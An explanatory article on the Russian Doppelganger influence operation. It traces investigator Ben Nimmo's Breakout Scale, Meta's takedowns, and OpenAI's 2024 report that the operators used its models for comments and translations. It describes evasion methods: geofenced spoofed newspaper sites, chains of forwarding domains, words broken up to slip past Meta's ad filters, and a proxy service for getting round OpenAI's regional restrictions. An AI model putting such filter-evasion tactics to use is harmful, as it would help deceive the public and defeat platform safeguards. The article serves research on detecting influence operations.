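# Ben Nimmo on the Russian Doppelganger Operation at Meta and OpenAI

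## Ben Nimmo, Doppelganger and the scale he uses to judge influence operations

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation, an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It has been running since May 2022 and is known for websites that copy European newspapers. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, was at Meta, the owner of Facebook, when it exposed Doppelganger in September 2022. He was at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when it reported in May 2024 that Doppelganger's operators had been using its models. Both companies found that few real people engaged with the material. The credibility of that finding depends partly on how investigators judge an operation's impact. Nimmo uses the Breakout Scale, a six-step ranking he published in 2020.

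### The operation and the investigator

Doppelganger is named for its fake copies of real newspapers' websites, which researchers call spoofed sites. The operators register a web address nearly identical to a newspaper's, copy the paper's design and publish their own articles under its masthead. They aim to weaken support for Ukraine against the Russian invasion, mostly among readers in Germany, France, Ukraine and the United States. The articles repeat four messages: sanctions on Russia don't work, Westerners hate Russians, the Ukrainian army is barbaric and full of neo-Nazis, and Ukrainian refugees are a burden on the countries that took them in. The operators also want Russian media to pick up the articles so that the same messages reach Russians. In December 2022 Meta said that two Russian firms were behind the operation, the Social Design Agency, which does marketing and political consulting,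 and Structura, an IT company.

Nimmo co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He was then the first director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, from 2019 to 2021. While there he devised the Breakout Scale and wrote a report on Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that China used to attack the Hong Kong protesters. Facebook, which became Meta later that year, hired him in February 2021. The Carnegie Endowment's profile page, *Ben Nimmo*, gives his title there as global threat intelligence lead. He moved to OpenAI in February 2024, according to *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*, Zakrzewski's Washington Post profile from October of that year. OpenAI (2026) still listed him as principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team in June 2026.

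During both Doppelganger investigations, Nimmo worked for a company whose product the operators were using. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Zakrzewski that this gives Nimmo "certain incentives to downplay the impact". Linvill was talking about OpenAI, but the point applies equally to Meta. These incentives don't show that any particular finding is wrong, but they make it more important that outsiders can check the findings. The scale helps somewhat, because Nimmo built it on things other people can look up, such as posts, news articles and public statements. But nobody outside OpenAI can see what a Doppelganger operator typed into ChatGPT, or whether the company found every account.

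### Why impact is hard to measure

The "impact" of an influence operation can mean its reach, which is how many real people saw the material, or its effect, which is whether the material changed what they thought or did. Journalists and politicians usually want to know about effect, but investigators can usually observe only some of the reach.

In *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, Nimmo points out that even the people who run influence operations struggle to measure their own results. It is harder for outsiders, because they lack reliable information about what the operators are trying to achieve. Doppelganger, for example, looks like a failure if its aim is to win over German readers, because it reaches very few of them. But if part of the aim is to get quoted in the Russian press, an article could succeed with almost no German readers.

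It is also hard to tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind. To show that a fake article turned someone against sanctions, a researcher would need to know what that person thought beforehand, whether they read the article, and what else might have changed their mind. An investigator who has just found a cluster of fake accounts has none of this information. Nimmo acknowledged this in a chapter for a handbook on investigating influence operations, which Jackson and Smith (2022) introduced for the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote that measuring an operation's actual impact on a country would require later analysis of much larger datasets. Introducing a 2020 interview with him, Brookings presented the scale as a way round this problem, since analysts can use it without measuring changes in the audience's behaviour.

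Likes, shares and comments can be a poor measure of an influence operation's impact, because the operators' own fake accounts can supply them. Nimmo discusses this problem in *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, a University of Michigan teaching video. Investigators need to find authentic engagement, meaning reactions from real people outside the operation, but even that leaves out everyone who read a post without reacting. In the video, Nimmo offers two questions that investigators can answer: where is the story spreading, and who is picking it up?

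Nimmo also wanted a scale because operators can exploit people's fear of influence operations to claim an impact they never had. If the public already believes that Russian trolls can swing elections, a troll farm with no readers can still make itself look powerful, and investigators will have a hard time contradicting it without an agreed way to say that an operation had no impact. Overstating an operation's success therefore helps its operators.

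### The six categories

Nimmo turned his two questions into a test of whether content left the community where it started and whether it left the platform where it started. He defines a community as a group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source. Examples include a Facebook group, a cluster of Twitter users who follow each other, and the readers of a local paper. His definition of a platform includes social networks, traditional media, celebrities' public statements and, in rare cases, a real-world event. He borrowed the idea of numbered categories from the system for ranking tropical storms.

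| Category | How far the content has got |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

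These are the definitions of 2020. The chapter of 2022 supplies examples for each.

For Category One, Nimmo describes a network of Twitter bots that all post the same message and retweet each other while no one else joins in. He also includes some fiercely partisan Facebook pages, even ones with thousands of followers, provided that nobody spreads their posts elsewhere. The followers already agree, so the page wins no converts. An operation can have a large audience and still be in Category One, because the scale measures spread between groups rather than audience size.

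Category Two includes two very different kinds of operation. One of Nimmo's examples is Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and typically got no reaction from real users. Another is a set of Instagram memes posted in October 2019 by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm known for its campaign around the 2016 US election. The memes reached several real communities, including supporters of Black Lives Matter, gun-rights supporters and conservatives, but never spread beyond Instagram. OpenAI's May 2024 report put Doppelganger in Category Two, but the category number alone doesn't indicate which kind of operation it was.

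Spamouflage reached Category Three in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began sharing its Twitter and YouTube posts. Nimmo treats this level as a tipping point because journalists who cover social media are likely to notice the operation soon.

An operation can jump to Category Four when journalists report its posts. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times ran an article about a Twitter backlash against Starbucks' decision to hire refugees and illustrated it with two tweets, both from Internet Research Agency accounts. In the chapter, Nimmo specifies that the claims be reported "uncritically", but adds that a report need not endorse them, only bring them to new people. This leaves it unclear whether an article that quotes a fake story to debunk it would count, and he urges reporters to be careful about giving operators a breakout moment.

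Secondary Infektion is also the example for Category Five. Before the British election of 2019, its operators planted leaked documents about US-UK trade online, and Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, unveiled them on the campaign trail. This put an operation that almost nobody had read at the centre of a national election. Nimmo ranks a famous person above a newspaper because a candidate who repeats a story tends to set off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star who repeats it brings it to people who may not follow the news.

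An influence operation reaches Category Six when it prompts a policy response or action on the street. For example, the Pakistani government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that was part of Indian Chronicles, a fifteen-year operation that the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed. Nimmo also puts the storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021 in this category, because it followed a sustained false story about election fraud.

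The top category changed a little between the two texts, and the later version seems clearly better. In 2020 Nimmo included any operation that contained a call for violence, which taken literally would put an unread post on an obscure forum in the top category. By the time of the Jackson and Smith handbook, he required a real effect or a credible risk of one, with detailed signs that the operators intended it and were able to cause it. Organising rival protests at the same time and place qualifies, but a vague threat does not.

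Suppose that operators post a meme on one forum claiming that a city is giving new flats to refugees ahead of local families. If only the forum's regulars share it, the operation is in Category One, however many members the forum has. If a national newspaper then runs the meme with an article on "anger over refugee housing", without checking where it came from, the operation moves to Category Four. It can skip Two and Three because the categories record the furthest point the content has reached and don't have to come in order. If the housing minister reads the article and orders an inquiry into the city's waiting list, the operation reaches Category Six.

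Below Category Six, the scale deals almost entirely with exposure. The rating in this story doesn't depend on anyone believing the meme, and it would stay the same even if a poll found that every reader of the newspaper disbelieved it. The minister's inquiry is the first solid evidence that the meme affected anyone's behaviour.

### Reading a rating

For that reason Nimmo says that the scale measures "potential impact". He reasons that an operation can't influence people who never see it, but that people who do see it aren't necessarily influenced. A rating of Five is therefore weaker evidence of effect than it might appear, because the audience may have been unmoved. A low rating is more informative, at least if the investigators looked in the right places, which they may not have done. Nimmo warns that the data behind a rating will probably be incomplete and that investigators should revise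 the rating when they find more. The principle also works best for operators who want a large audience, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale has limits when applied to other kinds of operation.

Doppelganger is a long-running operation, and Nimmo advises treating such operations as a series of moments, each with its own category. He compares two videos from another operation, Spamouflage. One, from November 2020, had a garbled headline with most of the spaces missing. It appeared on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers, and on Twitter, where a cluster of probably automated accounts with cartoon cats for profile pictures retweeted each other and no one else took notice. Nimmo rates it Category Two. The other, about what had happened to the United States in the coronavirus pandemic, reached Category Five when the Venezuelan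 foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo concludes that Spamouflage stayed consistently at Category Two, with occasional breakthroughs to Five. A single category for an operation that has lasted years describes its usual reach, and one article that happens to spread widely can make that rating out of date.

An operation with a low rating can still be worth tracking. Investigators could connect the British trade leak to Secondary Infektion because earlier researchers had documented its methods while it was still failing. For Category One and Two operations, Nimmo suggests it may be better to keep watching until investigators are confident who is responsible. He would report a Category Three operation to the platforms first and delay telling the public, since publicity could push it into Category Four. Category Five and Six operations are more likely to call for immediate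 exposure. He also wants investigators to publish their rating alongside their findings, so that colleagues can dispute it and the announcement doesn't make a weak operation look powerful.

Nimmo told Zakrzewski in 2024 that he was still using the scale at OpenAI. The company's ratings stayed low until October 2026, which fits Linvill's suspicion but would also be true if the operations really were weak. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI then gave two operations, from Russia and Iran, ratings of 4 and 5 out of 6, the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact. The operators had used fake journalist personas to plant propaganda in real media outlets. These high ratings for operations that used OpenAI's own product are some evidence against the charge that the company always plays such operations down.

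## Meta's exposure of the fake news sites, 2022 and 2023

Journalists found Doppelganger before Meta did. Lars Wienand of t-online, a German news site that the operators were copying, spotted the campaign on 26 August 2022 and found more than 30 fake sites, according to DW's *Fake news sites steal media brand names* (2022). His outlet got one taken offline in the Netherlands within three days, but it soon reappeared in Colombia. The public broadcaster ZDF also reported on the network. Meta announced its takedown on 27 September. Nimmo and Torrey wrote in *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China* (2022) that the German reporting had prompted their investigation.

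They also credited the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which Nimmo had co-founded. Its researchers had independently found six Facebook Pages that posted about Germany's energy crisis, mostly through paid ads. DFRLab's *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (2022) came out on the same day as Meta's report. The name Doppelganger comes from EU DisinfoLab, which had started work on 30 August after reading t-online's article. Its report, *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022), also appeared on 27 September, with technical analysis by the Swedish foundation Qurium.

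Meta removed the network for coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. Under this policy, its investigators look at how accounts behave rather than what they post.

### From petitions to copied newspapers

On 27 May 2022 the operators put a German petition on Change.org demanding that the government end its "unacceptable generosity" toward Ukrainian refugees. They signed it "Freies Deutschland" (Free Germany) and used it to advertise a channel on the messaging app Telegram. A Facebook Page with the same name and no followers promoted the petition and the channel, and fake accounts promoted all three. One of these accounts posted the link under articles from three German news outlets within five minutes, with a different comment each time. Nimmo and Torrey found that almost all the Facebook shares came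 from the operation's own accounts.

The operators also made videos that blamed sanctions for rising prices and accused Ukrainian refugees of theft, violence and dodging train fares. They posted the same footage with German, English or Italian subtitles. Small media brands such as "Nothing But Truth" carried the videos on YouTube. In early June, the brands mostly switched to memes and short posts on Facebook, but Nimmo and Torrey didn't know why.

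RRN, or Reliable Recent News, was a more ambitious brand that published long articles in seven languages. Nimmo and Torrey date it to 6 June, when the operators set up rrn.world, but the site already existed under another name. ISD's *Pro-Kremlin network impersonates legitimate websites and floods social media with lies* (2022) traces it to "Reliable Russia News", whose web address was registered on 10 March. The earliest mentions ISD could find came five days later, when one of the site's articles was shared by a Telegram channel associated with Rossotrudnichestvo, the Russian government's agency for cultural exchange and foreign aid, and by 17 Facebook accounts belonging to the agency's cultural centres abroad. Russian diplomatic missions in five countries later shared RRN links too. The March posts don't show that the agency ran the site, but they are stronger evidence of a connection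 to the state than the later ones, because few outsiders could have known about a site that was five days old.

The operators began copying newspapers in early June. By 14 July, Nimmo and Torrey counted more than 15 spoofed sites: five German, four British, three Latvian, two French, two Italian and one Ukrainian. From 16 July the operators created at least 40 more, all copies of German outlets by Meta's count. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* includes an exception, a copy of the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel from September, but both lists clearly show the shift to Germany.

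Many of the German articles were about the cost of living. One fake Spiegel page was about breweries struggling with energy and grain prices, and the demand that Germany lift the sanctions appeared only in a caption at the end of its video. The operators also followed the news. On 21 August Chancellor Olaf Scholz travelled to Canada for talks about gas, and over the next two days five Facebook Pages posted a cartoon of a "Dr. EuroReich" cutting off Russian gas to a patient representing the German economy. DFRLab found that none of the five posts got any reactions.

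When Meta began blocking the fake addresses in September, the operators registered new ones faster. Most of the new addresses were misspelled German phrases, including a dozen or more versions of "Offene Meinung" (open opinion). By December, Meta (2022) had counted hundreds of new websites.

### The fake Guardian and the fake accounts

On 7 July the operators registered a web address resembling the Guardian's and used it for an article claiming that Ukraine had staged the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, during the Russian occupation. They copied a real Guardian journalist's photo and the timestamp of an article the journalist had published that day. Links to the Guardian's front page and live news ticker worked. Some other links were dead, and the banner asking readers to support the paper was missing, but a reader who clicked around for a minute might well not have noticed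 that the site was fake.

The headline, "Video: False Staging in Bucha Revealed!", was less convincing. The article also tied Boris Johnson's resignation as British prime minister to evidence supposedly found on an abandoned phone in the Ukrainian city of Lysychansk. ISD traced the story to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel. The operators published the article in Italian on a fake ANSA site and in German on a fake Spiegel site on the same day, and RRN carried it in six languages.

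The operators hid the fakes from casual inspection. Anyone who typed in only a spoofed site's domain usually landed on the real newspaper's site. The full link to a German article worked only from a German internet connection. Qurium's staff, who tried it from elsewhere, got the Grimm fairy tale "Old Sultan" instead.

The operators put far less effort into the accounts that spread these links. They created Facebook accounts in batches and gave many of them AI-generated faces. An unusually large number claimed to work at Netflix. Their Pages had names like "Splendid lc8", and dozens used the Gothic "F" of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung as a logo, including one that described itself as a restaurant. Of the 169 Pages that DFRLab reviewed, 122 had never posted anything. The fake accounts mostly pasted links under other people's posts, often on popular Pages and relevant news stories. But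 they also commented on sports and fashion posts, and one replied to a wrestling company's "Good morning" post with a remark about weapons for Ukraine.

Nimmo and Torrey reported that Meta's automated systems had already removed most of the accounts, Pages and ads before the investigation began. Alaphilippe and colleagues found most of the Facebook networks they were tracking still online in mid-September. These findings can both be true, since outsiders could only track what the automated systems had missed. Apparently, the systems removed the accounts one at a time, and no one at Meta recognised that a single operation was behind them until journalists identified it.

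### What $105,000 in ads bought

| What Meta removed or counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 1,633 |
| Facebook Pages | 703 |
| Facebook Groups | 1, with fewer than 10 members |
| Instagram accounts | 29 |
| Followers of the Pages | about 4,000 |
| Followers of the Instagram accounts | about 1,500 |
| Spending on ads | about $105,000 |

The ad spending works out at roughly $19 per follower, which would be a very high price if the operators had been trying to gain followers. But people can see a Page's ads without following it, so this figure doesn't measure how many people saw them.

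DFRLab found one ad, aimed at Germany and about Nazi symbols in Ukraine's Azov Battalion, that cost at most $2,000 and had between 500,000 and 600,000 impressions, or displays on a screen. One person can account for several impressions and may have scrolled past every time, but the ad still had about a hundred times as many impressions as the whole network had followers. ISD looked at 29 ads and counted 1.46 to 1.73 million impressions in France, 248,000 to 299,000 in Germany and 100,000 to 125,000 in Italy. Its total for Germany is smaller than DFRLab's figure for a single ad, so the two samples clearly cover different ads, and neither comes close to covering the whole campaign. Outsiders couldn't compile a full list because the operators had labelled few of the ads as political, and Meta's public library keeps only ads with that label.

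Meta could have settled the question because it knows how often it displayed each ad, but Nimmo and Torrey published only the spending and the follower counts, not the impressions. The company said it had stopped the operation before it could gain a large audience, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta disables Russia’s anti-Ukraine propaganda targeting Europe* (2022). That claim is harder to defend than the finding about engagement, which is supported by good evidence from outside the company. ISD found little or no authentic interaction with most of the posts it analysed on Facebook and Twitter. Alaphilippe and colleagues concluded that most of the likes were fake and that the operators had paid for them. Real users left comments such as "you have been given a bonus of 800 rubles".

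There were exceptions. In July the operators used a fake copy of the Ukrainian news agency RBC to run a poll asking Ukrainians whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. A fake Bild site then announced that 68% had chosen Russia. On 27 July a local politician from the far-right AfD shared the Bild article on a Facebook page with 990 followers. A month later an anti-migration page in Saxony shared a fake Welt article. That page had 29,970 followers, more than five times as many as the operation's Pages and Instagram accounts had together. ISD, which found both cases, couldn't tell whether the people running these pages knew that the articles were fake. Both pages had posted pro-Kremlin material before, so many of their followers probably already agreed with the message.

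### Did the operators overreach?

Nimmo and Torrey called the operation "an attempted smash-and-grab against the information environment". They meant that the operators were pushing out as many links as possible, hoping some real people would see them before anyone noticed the fraud. They did not think the operators were seriously trying to build a lasting audience.

In an NPR interview, carried in GPB's *Facebook takes down Russian network impersonating European news outlets*, Nimmo added that the operators had "overreached themselves" by choosing such famous brands. A copy of Spiegel may draw more readers than an unknown site, but German readers know what Spiegel looks like and some will notice something wrong. The events of that summer mostly support this. RBC warned its readers about the fake poll on 11 July, t-online exposed the wider campaign, and Spiegel published its own warning.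 But the operators had been copying German newspapers since early June, so they still had nearly three months before Wienand's discovery.

EU DisinfoLab's researchers were blunter about the results. They wrote that "Doppelganger is undoubtedly a sophisticated operation, but it is also a failure", and suggested that its funders reconsider their spending. But they also thought the operators had a second aim, to convince Western audiences that nobody could stop Russian disinformation. Their main evidence was that the operators carried on after the German press exposed them in August. News coverage of a huge Russian campaign would serve such an aim even if nobody read the operation's own articles. The second aim is still a guess, though, and contractors paid for output would also have carried on.

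### The two companies behind it

EU DisinfoLab did not name a culprit. Qurium had found Russian file names in the fake videos, and one editing computer was set to the Irkutsk time zone in Siberia, but Alaphilippe and colleagues could not entirely rule out that someone was impersonating Russians. Meta had said only that the network originated in Russia.

On 15 December 2022, Meta added that its investigators had linked the network to Structura National Technologies and the Social Design Agency. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) repeated the attribution and noted that the network was the 200th influence operation Meta had taken down. Neither text explains how the investigators made the link, so outsiders could not verify it at the time. The European Union sanctioned both firms in July 2023.

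That the operators were commercial contractors also helps explain why they tracked each fake article as a separate campaign. Qurium had noticed that they did this with Keitaro, a program on the spoofed sites that advertisers use to count clicks. It suggested that the operators had to report their results to a supervisor or client, though it admitted that they might simply have been in the habit of using advertising software.

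### The largest operation, with almost no audience

The takedown did not keep Doppelganger off Facebook. In *Facebook silent as pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign rages on*, an article for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, Bernhard (2023) reviewed hundreds of its ads and found that it had been advertising there again since February 2023 at the latest. The operators created Pages with names like "furtive toes" almost daily, and most disappeared within a day or two. The ads whose budgets he could see had cost up to 500 euros each, and together they reached thousands of users in Germany. Some ads led to a fake copy of the German interior ministry's website that announced an invented plan to "redistribute" Ukrainian refugees to private homes. Meta would not tell Bernhard how the ads were getting past its checks. He also found that both Russian firms still had Facebook and Instagram profiles in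 July.

In August, Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Threat Report* that Meta had banned the two firms, but did not say when. They called Doppelganger the "largest and most aggressively persistent" covert influence operation from Russia since 2017. By then, Meta had blocked more than 2,000 of the operation's web addresses and tens of thousands of attempts to run fake accounts and Pages.

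The operation had also spread to the United States and Israel, with copies of the Washington Post, Fox News and two Israeli news sites. The operators based their fake Washington Post article on a faked video in which President Zelensky seemed to admit that he was a CIA puppet. They presented it as an interview, with the byline and timestamp of a real one that the paper's Berlin bureau chief had published that day. The article got no engagement on Facebook or Instagram. The operators also copied government sites, but their French and Ukrainian versions of NATO's website had English menus.

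Doppelganger could rank high for size and still reach few people because Nimmo and colleagues ranked it by what the operators put in, such as accounts, websites and months of work. They summed it up as "high input – low output". Another network in the same report had 34 Facebook accounts, 49 Pages and some Groups and Instagram accounts, and spent about $21,000 on ads, yet its Pages had about 1.9 million followers. Some of those followers may have been fake, but the total was still far higher than Doppelganger's. The network's operators wrote for their own country, Turkey, and mixed politics with sport and entertainment.

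Meta's own blocking also inflated the count of web addresses, because each block gave the operators a reason to add more. Until mid-September 2022 they posted direct links to the spoofed sites. Once Meta blocked those, they registered cheap backup addresses that forwarded visitors to the fakes, often through several stops. When Meta blocked the backups, they moved on to others, and from the end of 2022 they used sites that were probably hijacked, with names about power washers, casinos and the early signs of gonorrhoea. The 2,000 addresses are therefore good evidence of persistence, but most only forwarded visitors to a much smaller number of fake newspapers.

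To explain why anyone would keep paying for the operation, Nimmo and his colleagues suggested that the firms might be trying to influence their clients as well as the public. A contractor that is still being paid has an interest in continuing a campaign that doesn't work and in telling the client that it does. They warned against judging such an operation's impact by its persistence or its operators' claims. The explanation is plausible, but the report contains no invoices, contracts or messages to clients that would confirm it.

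As their own evidence on impact, they reported that they had not seen real people amplifying the fake accounts and Pages. That evidence covers only Meta's platforms, and ISD had found at least 4,286 tweets linking to the spoofed sites in about a month of 2022. It also doesn't address the ads Bernhard had found, and the August report gives neither spending nor impressions for them.

Nimmo's last account of Doppelganger at Meta, the November 2023 *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, 2023), described a new group of websites with invented names such as Spicy Conspiracy, 50 States of Lie and Der Leitstern. The American sites carried what looked like articles from mainstream US outlets, altered to cast doubt on the country's democracy, and the French and German ones covered migration and border security. The operators, who had mainly written about Ukraine and foreign policy,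 were now covering domestic politics as well. Because the brands were invented, suspicious readers had no original to compare them with, which removed the weakness Nimmo had pointed out a year earlier. He and his colleagues still saw little sharing by real people on Meta's platforms.

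## OpenAI's finding of May 2024: comments, translations and articles written with its models

The security company Recorded Future made an early claim that Doppelganger was publishing AI-written text. In *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network "Doppelgänger"* (2023), it argued that a language model had probably written the articles on Election Watch, another of the American sites in Meta's November 2023 report. ZeroGPT, a program that estimates how much of a text is machine-written, flagged many of the articles and scored one at 66%. The analysts admitted that such programs are unreliable, so they also read the articles. They found a lot of "moreover" and "furthermore", and final paragraphs that began "In conclusion", though many human writers use these too. One of the analysts, Brian Liston, said in CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*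 that the articles' reach was "negligible", with at most a handful of views per social media post.

A week earlier, Nimmo and colleagues had thought the articles were altered copies of US news stories. Both accounts could be right, since the operators could have used a model to alter the stories, but neither team could see how the text was produced.

OpenAI could see this, at least for its own models. On 30 May 2024 it announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had disrupted five influence operations in three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Doppelganger was one of the Russian ones. Nimmo spoke for the company about the findings and is the only author listed on the full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). The Doppelganger chapter is also on the company's website as a separate case study, *Operation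 "Doppelganger"* (2024), which is signed only "OpenAI" and dated 1 May, although it mentions a check from 20 May. Neither version mentions Election Watch, so the 2023 claim remains unconfirmed.

### Four groups of accounts

OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts. They worked differently enough to suggest that the operation had separate teams for separate jobs.

The first cluster used the models to write short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish. The operators posted these on X and on 9GAG, a site where people share memes and vote on them. The memes, videos and links that went with the comments don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models, and some of the memes were years old. On 9GAG the accounts typically had celebrities or cats as profile pictures, and they posted in channels about pets, sport and dating. On X most accounts made only one or two posts each. This cluster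 reached the models through a service that helped people in Russia get round OpenAI's regional restrictions. The service was linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic, and OpenAI disabled its access.

In the second cluster, people seem to have written the original articles. The operators supplied these in Russian and had the models translate them into English and French. Many of the translations then appeared on rrn.media, RRN's later address. The same accounts also had the models write short comments about the articles for social media. Machine translation was presumably useful to a site with so many language editions.

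It is harder to tell who wrote the third cluster's articles. Its accounts used the models to generate, proofread and correct articles in French, which the operators published on franceeteu.today. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the text was generated and how much was only corrected, so the site could have been mostly machine-written or mostly written by people who wanted their French checked.

The fourth cluster worked in German. Its accounts used the models to turn material from grenzezank.com into short posts for a Facebook Group and a Facebook Page named after the site. The site's name means roughly "border dispute", and its articles attack Ukraine, NATO and the German government.

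The operators also asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and of critics of Russia, and the models refused. The refusals may not have hindered them much, because they had published political cartoons without OpenAI's help in 2022.

OpenAI did not publish how many accounts were in the four clusters or how many texts they generated. It found that all five operations mixed AI material with other content, but there is no way to tell how much of Doppelganger's content was AI material.

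### How the texts led back to Doppelganger

OpenAI linked the texts to Doppelganger largely by finding where they were published. Its investigators knew what the models had written and could look for the same words in public. Finding a translation on rrn.media was strong evidence, because outsiders can't normally publish there. Other researchers had already tied the websites to Doppelganger. Recorded Future, for instance, had linked grenzezank.com to it in December 2023, partly because the operators promoted the site through the same kind of forwarding addresses they used for their fake newspapers.

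The comments on X are less direct evidence. They usually came with an apparently random link, such as "solarpanelfor.sale", that forwarded readers to one of Doppelganger's known websites. Meta cautioned in its report that same week that sharing an operation's links isn't enough to attribute an account to it, since ordinary users may share them too. But ordinary users are unlikely to repeatedly attach disguised links to machine-written comments from accounts that post once or twice and stop, so the attribution to Doppelganger seems sound. OpenAI described the account holders as people acting on the operation's behalf and did not name the Social Design Agency or Structura.

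As in 2022, the operators set their websites to open only in the targeted country, but this time they made mistakes. Some English, German and Polish articles opened only from a French internet connection. One comment on X, written by a model, called for dialogue instead of violence in politics and linked to RRN's German edition. On 20 May a reader in Germany who followed the link could not have seen the page.

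### Eleven upvotes and 93 downvotes

On 9GAG, a typical post from the operation got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from accounts that also posted its material, and 15 to 200 downvotes. Three to five accounts replied to each post with something like "hahaha" or "lol". Those accounts never engaged with anything else, and most had the same creation date.

One post in 9GAG's Motor Vehicles channel did particularly badly. Its caption, written by a model, was about Ukraine and the US border, but its video was a collage of news footage about Gaza, apparently because the operators had mixed up their videos. The first three comments came from accounts created in late April 2024 that had only ever been active on the operation's posts. Three much older accounts, with a wide range of other activity, then called them fake. When OpenAI recorded the votes, the post had 93 downvotes and 11 upvotes, probably not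 all from real people.

The downvotes suggest that dozens of real people saw the post. This is consistent with OpenAI's assessment, which concluded only that the campaigns had not earned "substantial positive engagement" from authentic audiences. Some voters may have rejected the message, while others may have been annoyed by the bots or by a war video in a channel about cars.

A typical post on X had around 1,000 shares, no likes and no replies. One post did get three replies, all calling it a fake. OpenAI concluded that the sharing was probably fake. If a thousand real people had shared a post, at least a few would almost certainly have liked it or replied, but an operator who automated or bought only shares would get this result. Anyone who looked only at the share count would have thought the posts were successful.

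These figures are good evidence about the comments on X and 9GAG but cover only part of what the four clusters produced. OpenAI published no readership figures for the articles on RRN or franceeteu.today, or for the Facebook Group and Page.

### What the Category Two rating covers

OpenAI placed this activity in Category Two of the Breakout Scale because it appeared on several platforms without breaking out on any of them. Secondary Infektion was a Category Two operation for the same reason. OpenAI placed the other Russian operation in the report, which it named Bad Grammar, in Category One because it posted only on Telegram. Bad Grammar did about as badly with real people as Doppelganger, whose higher rating reflects only how widely its operators posted.

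OpenAI also limited the rating to "the activity that was related to the use of our models", whereas for Spamouflage it rated the operation itself. The rating therefore excludes Doppelganger's Facebook ads and any articles that its operators wrote by hand or with another company's AI. None of the websites that OpenAI named in the case study was a spoofed site. OpenAI left the qualification out of its announcement, which states that none of the five operations scored higher than a 2. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* repeated that simpler version. A reader could easily take it as a verdict on Doppelganger as a whole, which OpenAI had not given.

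Nimmo acknowledged the limits of what he could see. "What you have is what we've got so far," he said in Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns*, which noted that operators could be using other companies' models or open-source ones. There was already reason to think Doppelganger was spreading more AI text than OpenAI had counted. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI, Meta, and TikTok Crack Down on Covert Influence Campaigns, Some AI-Powered* (2024), it was also promoting material from CopyCop, a separate, probably Russian network that used generative AI to rewrite articles from real news outlets.

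### What Nimmo thought AI had changed

In an NPR story, Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia* (2024), Nimmo said that AI let the operators produce more text with fewer language mistakes, but left them with "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". He said they lacked a distribution system that could put the material in front of people in a believable way. The Doppelganger case fits this well. Most of the accounts posting on X had almost no history, and articles in correct German couldn't persuade German readers if they were unable to open them.

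His report also lists faked engagement among the uses of AI, but its examples come from other operations. Spamouflage and the Israeli operation used the models to write both their posts and the replies to them. Doppelganger's accounts on 9GAG mostly replied "lol", and OpenAI did not report that a model had written those replies.

OpenAI's main conclusion was that its models had not "meaningfully increased" the operations' reach or engagement, but it published no before-and-after figures for Doppelganger. This hardly matters for the posts on X, which had no likes or replies, so there can't have been an increase worth mentioning. It matters more for the websites, for which OpenAI gave no figures at all.

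Engagement figures also don't measure cost. Justin Sherman, a think-tank fellow, told GZERO Media that a government already running influence operations would "of course" use generative AI to do it "faster and cheaper". Doppelganger's contractors would gain from the technology if they could get the same poor results with fewer translators. OpenAI's report usefully separates "effort and effect", but it doesn't estimate how much effort the models saved.

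"This is not the time for complacency," Nimmo told NPR, adding that operations which had failed for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". He had seen this happen with Secondary Infektion and the leaked British trade documents. He called the situation "evolution, not revolution", but told reporters that this could change. He later told EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, that a convincing AI-written article still reaches no one without a distribution network. He noted that Doppelganger was still running.

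### Meta's report of the day before

On 29 May, one day before OpenAI's announcement, Meta published a quarterly threat report with an update on Doppelganger. Nimmo was no longer among the authors. Meta called the operation "crude and largely ineffective" at building real audiences on social media, and said it had seen no new AI technique that would make influence operations harder for it to disrupt. Meta looked mostly at Facebook and Instagram and OpenAI mostly at X and 9GAG, so their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had studied the same posts.

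None of Meta's examples of AI use came from Doppelganger. OpenAI's models could have written the operation's Facebook ads in flawless German, but the operators would still have had to garble the text, because Meta's systems scanned for the operation's usual words and links. The operators broke words up, so that "Ukraine" became "U. kr. ai. n. e", or put an invisible space between every letter. This made the ads barely legible, and real users commented that they were the work of Russian trolls. Meta's investigators wondered whether the operators only wanted to record that they had attempted an ad.

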